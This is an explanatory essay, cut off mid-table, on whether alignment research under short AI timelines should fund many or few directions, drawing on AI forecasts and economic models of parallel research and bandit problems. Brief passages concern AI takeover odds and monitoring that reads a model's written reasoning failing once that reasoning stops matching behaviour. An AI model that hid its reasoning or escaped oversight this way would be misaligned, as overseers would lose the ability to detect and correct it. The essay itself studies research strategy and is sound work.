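# Broad or concentrated alignment research when AI timelines are short

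## The choice between many directions and few

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Some researchers study the internal workings of trained models, some design ways for people to check work that is too complicated to check directly, and some look for a mathematical account of what a well-behaved agent would be. Nobody knows which of these approaches will work on systems far more capable than today's. Many people in the field expect such systems within a few years, and they disagree about whether that is a reason to spread people and money over many approaches or to put most of them into a few.

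A funder with $30 million and about three years in which the results can still matter could back thirty projects with $1 million each, perhaps enough for a researcher or two and a modest computing bill. It could instead back three projects with $10 million each, enough for a proper team, some engineers and experiments on larger models. The thirty projects are more likely to include an idea that works, but each of the three is more likely to get far enough to be useful. Given twenty years, the funder could try the thirty first and then build up the best of them, but three years may not be long enough to do both.

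### Breadth, depth and learning as you go

A direction is a line of research with its own central idea, which could succeed or fail separately from others. Breadth is the number of directions that receive resources, and depth is the amount each one receives. The portfolio is the full set of directions and the share of resources each receives. Capacity is all the people, money, computing power and AI labour available to divide among them. If capacity is fixed, more breadth means less depth on average, but depth can still vary widely between directions. For example, the funder could put $15 million into one direction and $1 million into each of fifteen others, which would support sixteen directions but put half the money into one.

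It is important to count directions rather than grants. Suppose all thirty small projects try to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If that reasoning comes to have little connection with what models then do, all thirty fail at once. In a correlated failure like this, several directions (or what looked like several) fail together because they share an assumption. Three large projects with unrelated assumptions would survive that surprise better.

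How many ideas to support and how speculative they should be are separate decisions, and an argument for one does not settle the other. A funder could back thirty modest improvements to methods that developers already use, which would make a broad portfolio but not a speculative one. Another could put the entire $30 million into one unproven mathematical theory, which would be highly concentrated and highly risky.

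People also confuse the choice between breadth and depth with the choice between exploration and exploitation. Exploration means trying options to learn their worth, and exploitation means using the option that looks best so far. Breadth versus depth concerns how to divide resources at one moment, while exploration versus exploitation concerns how to act as results arrive. If the funder gives thirty teams $200,000 each for six months, then divides the remaining $24 million among the best three, its strategy is broad for the first six months and concentrated after that.

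Breadth and exploration can each occur without the other. A team that works on one direction at a time, and drops each after four months if it disappoints, has a breadth of one but can explore nine directions in three years. A company that applies fifteen safety methods it already trusts, with no plan to find out which of them are effective, is broad but does not explore.

The staged plan is a good one if the results at month six help the funder judge which teams to keep funding. But a new team can easily spend its first six months hiring and setting up, in which case the funder would be choosing three teams based on how well they write progress reports.

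### Whose portfolio?

If 600 alignment researchers split into thirty groups of twenty, and each group worked full time on a different direction, the field would cover thirty directions even though each researcher worked on only one. If all 600 instead divided their time among the same five fashionable directions, each researcher would work more broadly, but the field would cover only five directions.

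Advice to specialise can be good for a researcher without being a guide to what the field as a whole should look like. Individuals have strong reasons to specialise, since it takes a long time to learn a direction's methods well enough to add to them. They also carry risks that the field does not. A researcher whose direction fails has lost three years of a career, but the field can absorb that loss if someone else's direction worked.

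An organisation sits somewhere in between. Its teams share code, computing infrastructure and managers, which is a reason to choose projects that can use the same tools. A company that trains its own frontier models can also run experiments that outsiders cannot, so concentrating on those makes some sense.

Whether a funder should support many directions or few depends largely on what other funders are doing. A funder with 2% of the field's money makes the field broader if it puts all of that money into a direction nobody else supports. If it spread the money over everything in the usual proportions, the field would be 2% larger but no broader. Nobody is in charge of the field's overall portfolio, which results from each funder's separate choices. If the funders all read the same papers and each pick their top three directions, the field may end up with about three, although nobody decided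 on that number.

### How short the timelines are

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It is short when much of the probability falls within the next few years. In public, people usually give only a point or two from this distribution, and the level they have in mind varies considerably.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is among those who think superintelligence could arrive soonest. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which humans would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk that AI systems take over within that year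 nearer to 10% than to 1%. Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano, lecturing in Toronto the week before, called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an essay of 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

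Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Erdil together on 27 November with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert above 50%. Patel summarised Erdil's figure as around 20%, though Erdil said "10-20%". They disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI systems find more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of computing power for AI research, which produces better systems again, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give that loop a high probability. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

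Other forecasters talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their forecasts depend heavily on how they define it. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expects it in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. Hassabis proposes a difficult test, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

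Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar, which he calls "minimal AGI". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg gave it a 50% chance by 2028, and expected full AGI, which would include feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis describes something much closer to Legg's full AGI, although the two predictions sound nearly the same in content and date.

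Some estimates are much longer. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone could score a forecast of "AGI 2027". AGI here means AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

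There are reasons to discount that figure. The survey came before the advances of the summer and autumn. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The accuracy of forecasts over eighteen months is weak evidence about 2050, but the errors were mostly underestimates of progress, which do not support a late date.

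Forecasts also change faster than grants do. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. That milestone is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A funder who had planned a three-year programme around the late 2029 forecast would have lost over a year of it to this revision.

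### From a date to a horizon

The funder needs to get a horizon from these forecasts, meaning the time left in which results can still be used. An AI takeover would end it, but minimal AGI might not, since people could continue alignment research afterwards with more help. The horizon can also end before the event itself, because developers need some months to build a finding into the systems they train.

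If the intelligence explosion that Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed is the deadline for alignment research, their estimates give the odds that slow work will finish in time. A research direction that would produce something usable at the very end of 2028 has at least an 80% chance of arriving in time on Erdil's figure, and less than a 50% chance on Kokotajlo's. Even Kokotajlo's figure is far from zero, so someone with short timelines has reason to give slow work less weight but would need a further argument to drop it.

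A short timeline reduces the calendar time available for alignment research, but not necessarily the money. It may also come with much more AI labour, since the progress that shortens the timeline also produces AI systems that do research. Patel's essay cites figures from two AI companies. At OpenAI, use of internal coding agents by the heaviest-using tenth of researchers rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures cover AI development in general, so they show that such labour is growing but not how much of it will go to alignment.

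More capacity can make up for less time in some directions but not in others. Thirty researchers working for six years put in 180 researcher-years, as do sixty researchers working for three. If the work consists of many separate experiments, the two teams may get about equally far. But suppose a direction needs six rounds of eight months each, in which a team trains a model, studies it, and redesigns the training based on what it found. The six rounds take four years, so a team with three years can complete only four of them. This direction is limited by serial time, the calendar time it needs regardless of how many people join, because each step depends on the one before. Faster tools could shorten a round, but a second team would mostly produce its own version of the same four rounds.

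### What the choice turns on

The choice depends partly on how many directions could work. If most would succeed given enough resources, a funder loses little by picking three and seeing them through. If only a few could work and nobody can tell which, three picks will probably miss them, and thirty look better, provided $1 million is enough to identify a good idea. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. That is a reason not to rely on one approach, but it doesn't establish whether the next twenty each have a 30% chance or a 1% chance, or whether they would all fail for the same reason.

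The choice between many directions and few depends partly on how quickly failures can be recognized. If a funder can identify a dead end within a few months, it can start with many directions and move the money later, so the initial division of the budget hardly matters. If that takes three years, the funder has no time to change the initial division. Failures in alignment can be especially hard to catch early, because a method can work on every model that exists today and fail on a more capable one, when there may be no time left to try another.

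The choice also depends on whether extra people speed a direction up. If ten people can finish in a tenth of the time one person needs, concentration can make a slow direction fast enough to finish in the time available. If they finish only slightly sooner, because the steps must happen in order or because only one person understands the idea well enough to lead the work, most of the ten would do more good elsewhere.

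## Models of dividing a budget once, before results arrive

The funder's problem is easiest to analyse if the funder has to commit all $30 million on the first day. It picks its directions, divides the money among them, and finds out after three years whether anything worked. Three years leaves little time to move money later, so this one-off decision is worth studying by itself.

### Independent bets

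Suppose every direction has the same chance p of working, and the fate of one has no bearing on the others. Then n directions all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1, one direction gives a 10% chance of success, four give 34%, twelve give 72% and thirty give 96%. Each extra direction adds less than the one before, from 10 percentage points for the first to about 3 for the twelfth, because it only matters if all the others fail. Each one still adds something, so under this formula it is always better to add another.

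Economists have used this formula to work out how many attempts are worth paying for. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives an example in which each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of working, and a success is worth $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the attempts have to run at once, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. The most profitable number is higher when a success is worth more or when each attempt is less likely to work.

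That reasoning implies a huge number of attempts for a problem as important as alignment, but it doesn't account for the funder's fixed capacity. Scherer's decision maker can always buy another attempt for another $1,000 without taking resources from those already running. An alignment funder who adds a direction has less to give the others, yet the formula keeps p at 0.1 however little each direction receives.

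### What a direction needs before it can work

Dividing the $30 million into 12 units of $2.5 million puts the cost back into the model. Each direction has a 0.1 chance of being sound, meaning it would work given enough effort. An unsound direction fails at any level of funding.

First suppose that a sound direction needs at least 3 units to succeed, perhaps because the decisive experiment involves training a large model. Funding four directions with 3 units each gives a 34% chance of success. Putting all 12 units into one direction gives 10%, since the extra 9 units don't change whether the direction is sound. Funding twelve directions with 1 unit each gives zero, because none of them gets the 3 units it needs.

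Suppose instead that there is no such threshold, and a sound direction that receives x units succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x). One unit gives it a 63% chance of success, two give 86% and three give 95%. Because the first unit raises the chance most, spreading the budget across more directions is better. Funding twelve directions now gives a 54% chance of at least one success, compared with 33% for four.

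With this second curve, twenty-four directions at half a unit each do better still, at 62%, and the chance keeps rising towards 70% as the funder divides the budget further. Real projects don't work like that, because a new team first has to set itself up. If setup takes the first unit in each direction, and only the effort after that counts, the best number is five or six directions.

| Directions (units for each) | Threshold of 3 units | Diminishing returns | Diminishing returns after 1 unit of set-up |
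|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 (3) | 34% | 33% | 30% |
| 6 (2) | 0% | 42% | 32% |
| 12 (1) | 0% | 54% | 0% |

In the last column, funding four to seven directions gives between 30% and 32%, so the exact number matters little within that range. The danger is splitting the budget among so many directions that nobody gets past the set-up.

Someone who wants to fund twelve directions and someone who wants to fund four may therefore agree about how promising the ideas are, and disagree only about what $2.5 million buys. What it buys surely varies across alignment research. A mathematician working on a theory of well-behaved agents needs a salary and some colleagues, while a team testing a new way to train large models needs a lot of computing power. A sensible portfolio could be broad in the first kind of work and concentrated in the second.

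### Directions that take time

Effort spent on a research direction doesn't help if the direction can't be finished before the deadline. Suppose a sound direction is equally likely to need 2, 4 or 8 years of serial time. If the deadline is 10 years away, every sound direction finishes, and each direction keeps its original 0.1 chance of success. If the deadline is 3 years away, only sound directions that need 2 years finish, so each direction's chance falls to 0.033.

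Four directions now give a 13% chance of success instead of 34%. To get back to 34%, the funder would need about 13 directions.

That supports breadth only if the budget grows. If each direction needs 3 units, 13 directions cost 39 units, more than three times the budget. A funder that still has 12 units should still choose four directions and accept a 13% chance of success. With diminishing returns and no threshold, twelve directions were already better than four, and the shorter deadline slightly increases their relative advantage, from 54% against 33% to 23% against 12%. In these models, a shorter deadline mostly makes success less likely under every plan and has much less effect on how the plans rank.

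The conclusion changes if the funder can tell in advance which directions are quick. If speed is unrelated to soundness, four two-year directions have the full 34% chance even with the three-year deadline, and the funder should put its effort there. It may have to read about a dozen proposals to find four quick ones, but that takes little work. Imperfect judgement also helps, since four directions that look quick give a 24% chance if two-thirds of such directions really are.

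Researchers are often wrong about how long their work will take, and the funder shouldn't expect to predict it much better. Whether a direction is sound may well depend on how quickly it can be finished. The alignment researcher Nate Soares has argued that some important work needs a lot of serial time. If so, a portfolio of quick directions could leave out the ones most likely to solve the problem.

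Deadlines also affect whether to try approaches in parallel or one after another. Scherer recounts a 1961 example from the economist Richard Nelson about developing a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. Building two at once lowers it to $88 million and 50.8 months.

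Scherer added to Nelson's analysis the option of building up to three prototypes in turn and stopping at the first good one. This costs less, at $80.4 million, but takes an average of 65.7 months. If the aircraft is useless after month 40, building prototypes in turn has only a 40% chance of success, because a good design on the second try would not be ready until month 60. Building three prototypes at once has a 78% chance.

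In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought the case for parallel attempts was clearest when the technical advance is large, it is quite uncertain which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful because a cheap test has to use today's models, which may be a poor guide to later ones.

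### Directions that fail together

All these figures assume that directions fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on one assumption, as the thirty projects that read models' written reasoning do, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If each direction has a 20% chance of working when the assumption is true and no chance when it is false, its overall chance is still 10%.

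Four such directions give a 30% chance of at least one success, slightly below the 34% for four independent ones. Twelve give 47%, far below the 72% for twelve independent ones. Going from four directions to twelve therefore adds 17 percentage points instead of 38, and adding more can never raise the chance above 50%. If the twelve relied on three unrelated assumptions, four on each, the chance would be 65%, which recovers most of the lost benefit.

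*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example, which concerns safety techniques in use rather than research projects. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and a disaster happens only when all ten fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together.

To see where alignment lies between those extremes, Dung and Mai judged which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment techniques fail. Three of the techniques train a model on human ratings, on ratings by another AI, or on answers from a weaker supervisor. All three are easy to add to the way companies already build models, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if training for good behaviour generalises in a dangerous way to situations outside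 the training. They concluded that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses.

These judgements are exploratory, and the list of possible weaknesses doesn't include how likely each one is, so nobody can put the results into the formula yet. But they do suggest that a portfolio of variations on current training methods is much narrower than it looks.

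Economists who modelled the purchase of COVID-19 vaccines estimated how likely candidates were to fail for the same reason. In the model in *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021), a candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels. As of August 2020, they put the chance that a vaccine was feasible at all at 0.9. The chance that nothing would rule out a whole type of vaccine, or "platform", was 0.8 for a well-established platform and 0.6 for RNA vaccines, which had not yet been approved for human use. The chance of success was 0.8 for the subcategory within the platform and 0.5 for an individual candidate in the last phase of trials.

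With these figures, four late-stage candidates from the same subcategory of an established platform have a 54% chance of producing at least one success, and adding more from that subcategory could never raise the chance above 58%. Four candidates from different established platforms have a 71% chance. That is close to the 74% for four fully independent candidates, even though the four share the risk that no vaccine is feasible.

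Alex Tabarrok, one of the team, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Operation Warp Speed Needs to Go to Warp 10* (2020) that, as a rule of thumb, a portfolio needed 15 to 20 vaccine candidates for an 80–90% chance of at least one success. The candidates also had to be diverse, because if the first one on a platform fails, the second probably will too. The team could base its probabilities on decades of vaccine trials. Alignment has no such record, so a funder would have to guess how likely each assumption is to be true and which research directions share it.

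Researchers left to themselves may choose directions that are too similar. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two competing research teams. Similar projects are more likely to succeed or fail together, and more unusual projects cost more. Only the better result has any value to society, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. When one team chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if that team fails. Society gains from this but the team doesn't, so both teams choose projects that are too similar.

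The reward in alignment is less extreme than that, because a second team can earn credit for checking the first team's result. Dasgupta and Maskin set aside the value of such independent confirmation. They also allowed that one project can be best if the advantages of scale are large enough, the same qualification the 3-unit threshold introduced.

### One success or several

In the models so far, one success is enough, but alignment may need several partial solutions that work together. Developers might need a way to detect hidden misbehaviour, a training method that removes it, and a test that shows it has really gone. Without all three, they could be left with a system they can't safely use.

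Suppose the funder again has 12 units of effort, now to divide among three pieces of work, and x units solve a piece with probability 1 − e^(−x/4). If solving any one piece is enough, the chance of success is 95% under every division, because the chances of failure always multiply to e^(−3). If all three pieces must be solved, an even division gives a 25% chance of success, giving one piece 6 units and the others 3 each gives 22%, and leaving any piece out gives zero.

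Halving the budget reduces the chance of success from 95% to 78% if only one of the three needs to succeed, and from 25% to 6% if all three do.

When every piece is necessary, a funder has to cover all of them, which is a kind of breadth, but it can then afford fewer competing attempts at each. If every attempt needs 3 units and has a 10% chance, the funder can pay for four attempts: one at each of two pieces and two at the third. It would solve all three about one time in 500. No division of the budget would fix this, so the funder needs better ideas or more money. When every piece is necessary, shared assumptions also raise the chance of success instead of lowering it. If the three pieces in the earlier comparison succeeded or failed together, the chance of having all of them would rise from 25% to 63%.

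In other problems, separate successes add up. Scherer simulated this with random dart throws at boards with 100 payoffs, most small and a few enormous. The average payoff across 40 boards was about $7,000, while the best payoff on each board averaged about $335,000. If a throw cost $4,000 or less, the average net return was highest at 100 throws, the most Scherer tried. Alignment would be like this if many safety methods each prevented some harm and a few prevented most of it.

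### Testing options before choosing one

In the models above, the funder spends money on a direction to finish it. The funder can also spend money to learn which direction is best. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) works out how to divide a fixed number of tests among many options when the tests must be allocated before any results arrive. Its model has four steps.

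1. There are many options, and each has its own success rate between 0 and 1. The decision maker doesn't know the individual rates but knows how they are distributed. In the basic version, all rates are equally likely.
2. The decision maker has C samples, and assigns all of them in advance. It can put several on one option and none on another.
3. Each sample comes back as a success or a failure, with a probability given by that option's success rate.
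4. The decision maker estimates the rates from these results and chooses the option with the highest estimate. Its average payoff is the true success rate of the option it chose.

In the basic version, the estimate for an option with s successes in L samples is (s + 1)/(L + 2), so one success in one sample gives 2/3 and ten in ten give 11/12. The formula shows why breadth has limits. If the decision maker samples 100 options once each, about fifty will succeed, and nothing in the results separates the excellent ones from the lucky ones. The decision maker can only pick one of the fifty at random, whose success rate is 2/3 on average.

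With only 4 samples, it is still best to test four options once each. The paper's formula gives this an average payoff of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for testing two options twice each. With 10 samples, the best even division is five options with two samples each (0.72), and with 100 samples it is ten options with ten samples each (0.87). Testing two options 50 times each gives only 0.66, slightly worse than testing 100 options once each.

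When capacity is very small, it is generally best to give each option one sample. As capacity grows, the best strategy switches quite suddenly to testing fewer options more deeply. After the switch, the best number of options grows roughly as the square root of capacity, so a hundred times as many samples justifies only about ten times as many options. Following this square-root rule loses at most about 10% of the payoff from the best possible division. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* reports that people adjust in much the same way when they face this kind of choice.

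In the basic version, the switch away from testing each option once comes at 5 samples. It comes at 3 in a rich environment, where most options are good, and at around 10 in a poor one, where most are bad. A decision maker with 20 samples should test about five options in the rich environment and about ten in the poor one, where no option should get more than three samples. Above the switch, the best number of options to test also grows faster in the poor environment, with the number of samples to the power 0.64 instead of about 0.5. If good options are rarer still, testing each option once remains best up to much larger numbers of samples. This gives people who think that very few alignment directions could work a reason to favour breadth.

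Suppose a shorter horizon reduces capacity from 100 samples to 4. The best plan goes from ten directions with ten samples each to four directions with one sample each. The new plan is narrower if breadth means the number of directions, but broader if it means how thinly the funder spreads its effort. People who argue about breadth under short timelines could easily misunderstand each other if they use different definitions.

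The advice to spread out completely at small capacities depends on samples being indivisible. *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2022) replaces these samples with time, which the decision maker can divide as finely as it likes. Each option produces a noisy signal, and observing it for longer gives a more accurate estimate of the option's value. Capacity here depends on the total time available, how noisy the signals are, and how much the options differ.

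When capacity is small, the best plan is to watch exactly five options for equal times, whatever the distribution of their values. Watching more makes each signal so unclear that the final choice is close to random. At large capacities, the best number of options grows more slowly than capacity. If all values in a range are equally likely, it grows roughly as the cube root of capacity. With a bell-shaped distribution, which allows for rare outstanding options, it grows much faster, reaching about thirty at a capacity of 100.

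### Is a research grant like a sample?

Moreno-Bote and colleagues mention dividing a budget among research programmes as an example of the choice they studied. But a sample in their model is one noisy observation, while a research programme produces many observations, along with tools, trained people and sometimes a finished method.

Applying the square-root rule requires deciding what counts as a sample. If $200,000 buys one informative test of a direction, the $30 million buys 150 samples, and under the rule the funder would back about twelve directions with $2.5 million each. If a test costs $1 million, the funder would back five or six. If it costs $7.5 million, the funder has only four samples and should use one on each of four directions. Nobody has a good estimate of this cost for alignment, and it must vary greatly between directions.

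The model also assumes that extra samples always make an estimate more accurate. In alignment, a hundred experiments on today's AI systems could all be misleading about future systems in the same way, and repeating them would then increase confidence without improving accuracy. This weakens the case for depth, at least when depth means repeating the same experiment. The model also treats all options as equally promising at the start. A funder that already has good reasons to prefer some directions should test fewer.

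Research also builds on itself, which the sampling model leaves out. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, studied choices that branch like a tree, where each step leads to further possible steps and the payoff is the total along the best path. The decision maker again commits all its samples at once. It usually does best by testing a few options at each step so that it can look many steps ahead. Testing many options at the early steps does better only when capacity is low and good steps are rare, and then only slightly.

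That seems closer to research, but the decision maker can test a distant step without completing the earlier ones, which is impossible in a direction limited by serial time.

The biggest difference is that the decision maker in the sampling model chooses an option that is ready to use and collects the payoff, while a research direction still has to be developed after it is chosen. A funder that spends three years and $30 million finding out which direction is best has only a well-supported recommendation when developers need a working method. The model better describes a pilot round that takes a small part of the budget and leaves most of the horizon for developing the winner. A one-year pilot leaves fourteen years for development if the horizon is fifteen years, but only two if it is three, which is just enough for the quickest directions in the earlier example.

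## Models of learning as a deadline approaches

When a funder can change its plans as results arrive, instead of dividing the budget once, the main trade-off is between the work it gives up now to run a pilot round and the better choices the pilot lets it make later. Those choices are worth less when there is less time to use them.

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts. With each pull, the gambler may win something and also learns a little about that machine. The gambler has to decide how long to keep trying new machines before settling on the best one so far.

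### A one-year trial

Suppose an alignment team works on a known direction that yields 0.5 units of useful results a year. It could instead try a new direction, which has a 30% chance of yielding 1 unit a year and otherwise yields nothing. After a year of work on the new direction, the team would know whether it is productive.

During the trial year the team produces 0.3 units on average instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.2. There is a 30% chance that the new direction is good, in which case the team produces an extra 0.5 units in every later year. The average gain is therefore 0.15 units a year, which makes up the loss in 1.33 years. Counting the trial year, the trial raises the average total only if more than 2.33 years remain. With ten years left, trying the new direction produces an average of 6.15 units, compared with 5 for staying with the known one. With three years left the totals are 1.6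 and 1.5, and with two years they are 0.95 and 1.

If the trial is worth running, it is best to run it immediately. A team with five years left averages 2.9 units if it runs the trial in the first year and 2.6 if it waits until the third.

These figures depend heavily on how fast and accurate the feedback is. If the team needs two years to find out whether the new direction works, the break-even horizon doubles to 4.67 years. Inaccurate feedback does more damage than slow feedback. Suppose every good direction looks good after a year, but so do half of the worthless ones, and nothing later corrects the mistake. A direction that passes the trial then has only a 46% chance of being good, so its expected value is 0.46 units a year. That is less than the 0.5 the team already has, so the trial isn't worthwhile at any horizon. Alignment research may well have this problem, because tests on current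 models can mislead.

### When nobody knows the deadline

A simple way to model an uncertain deadline is to assume that it has a constant chance of arriving on the last day of each year, so the current year's work always counts. If that chance is 20%, next year's results have an 80% chance of counting, and the following year's have a 64% chance. The constant risk therefore acts like the discount rate an investor applies to future income.

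In the team's case, the trial is worth running if the yearly chance is below about 43%. At 43%, the average time left is 2.33 years, the same break-even point as before. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, which is below that threshold. If the chance stayed at one in three every year, even a team that shared his view would gain slightly from running the trial.

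Only the average matters here, because results add up from year to year. A team with equal chances of having one year or nine averages 2.9 units if it runs the trial and 2.5 if it doesn't, although half the time it runs out of time before it can use what it learned. So someone who puts much of their probability on the next two years, but has a long tail after that, should still give the tail significant weight when deciding whether to explore. The tail counts for less if AI systems will be doing the same research cheaply by then.

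Under a constant risk, unlike a fixed date, the expected time left never shrinks. A team that has got through three years at a 20% yearly risk still has five years left on average, and faces the same choice it faced at the start. Carnehl and Schneider (2022), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, left discounting, which acts like a constant risk, out of their main model because they wanted to study pressure that rises as a known date approaches. Most people with short timelines probably expect something in between, where the risk rises for a few years as AI improves. A rising risk makes early exploration more attractive relative to late exploration.

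### Scoring each direction separately

In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that, under certain conditions, a team doesn't have to plan for every possible sequence of results, even with thirty research directions to choose from. It can score each direction separately, always work on the one with the highest score, and do as well as any plan could.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the score as a comparison with a sure thing. Imagine offering the team a guaranteed yearly yield, which it can take now or fall back on after trying the direction. The direction's Gittins index is the guarantee at which the team doesn't mind which it does. For the untried direction, if h is the yearly chance that the horizon ends, the index is

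0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7h)

When h is 10%, the index is 0.81, so the team should try the new direction even if the known one yields 0.8 a year. The new direction yields only 0.3 on average, but its index is higher because the team can keep it if it is good and drop it if it isn't. The index falls to 0.56 when h is one in three and to 0.46 when h is 50%.

The same comparison with a fixed deadline gives an index of 0.81 with ten years left, 0.68 with five, 0.56 with three, 0.46 with two and 0.3 in the final year, when the index is just the average yield, with no bonus for what the team might learn. Lattimore (2015) points out in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* that this bonus tends to zero as a known deadline approaches.

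A fixed deadline also breaks the proof that following the index is best. Under a constant risk, a direction the team sets aside is just as valuable when they return to it. Under a fixed deadline, it loses value in the meantime, so its value depends on what else the team does first. Lattimore gives an example with two rounds and two options, one more uncertain than the other. A player who follows the index picks the less uncertain option once its expected yield is about 0.08 higher, but it is best to pick it only when the lead is at least about 0.12.

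In Lattimore's tests with two options and short horizons, the index strategy and the best plan behaved almost identically. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), the index strategy is a usable approximation when the horizon is fixed, and it approaches the best plan as the horizon grows.

The proof also requires the directions to be independent, which is a bigger problem for alignment. If a failure in one direction is evidence about the others, a team can't score them separately.

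### When only the final method counts

So far every year's results have counted. But if the danger comes mainly from one much more capable system, perhaps only the best method available at the deadline matters. Say the known direction has already produced a method worth 0.5. Even with one year left, trying the new direction then gives an average of 0.65 rather than 0.5, because the team can still use the existing method if the trial fails.

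With three years left and three untried directions of this kind, the team should keep trying them until it finds a good one, even if that takes all three. The chance that at least one is good is 66%, which raises the average value of the final method to 0.83. If each year's output counted, rather than only the final method, the team would try one direction and, if it failed, return to the known one because only two years would remain.

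Developers use alignment research both to make current models safer and to prepare for later ones. People who care mostly about superintelligence have more reason to keep exploring new approaches close to the deadline than people who want each year's models to be safer.

The amount of time left can also affect which options to explore. Scully and Terenin give an example of Pandora's box, a search problem from economics in which the searcher pays to open boxes and keeps the contents of only one. The searcher already has 10, and opening either of two closed boxes costs 1. Box A has a one-in-two chance of containing 14, box B has a one-in-five chance of containing 18, and each is otherwise empty.

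A searcher who can open only one more box should open A, for an average of 11, against 10.6 for B. A searcher with time for both should start with B, because they can still open A if B is empty. That order averages 11.4, against 11.3 for starting with A. The difference is tiny in this example, but the pattern makes sense for research, where long shots are best tried early, while there is still time to fall back on something likelier.

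A searcher who opens a box learns exactly what it contains and can use the contents immediately. But in alignment, a promising result usually needs much more work before a developer can rely on it. If a new method takes two years to develop after its one-year trial, a trial that starts less than three years before the deadline is useless, even when only the final method counts.

### A first idea and the search for an alternative

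Carnehl and Schneider built their model around this delay. Someone has to solve a problem by a fixed deadline and can spend time in two ways. "Doing" means working on a first idea, which could yield a solution at any moment if it is sound but never will if it is flawed. "Thinking" means searching for an alternative. This is slower but eventually makes progress, which then takes more time to turn into a solution. Progress that arrives right at the deadline is therefore worthless. Both activities take effort.

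In this model, the best policy provably has at most one period of thinking. It takes one of three forms: doing throughout; thinking, then doing; or doing, then thinking, then doing again.

With unlimited time, the person would start with the first idea if it looked promising enough, because it might save them the effort of a search, and would turn to thinking after enough failure. With a deadline but no cost of effort, a person with enough time thinks first, because early progress leaves the most time for conversion, and switches to the first idea when it is getting too late to convert anything else. The two motives together produce the do-think-do pattern, in which the person returns to the first idea with no more confidence in it than before, because nothing else could work in time. Carnehl and Schneider call this last phase a "Hail Mary", after the last-second pass in American football.

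Suppose the first idea has a 75% chance of being sound, and a sound idea takes 16 months on average to produce a solution. The search takes a year on average, and conversion takes another year. A solution is worth ten times the cost of a year's effort. The best policy in the model then depends on the deadline as follows.

| Time until the deadline | What to do while nothing has worked |
|---|---|
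| Up to 1.2 years | Work on the first idea throughout |
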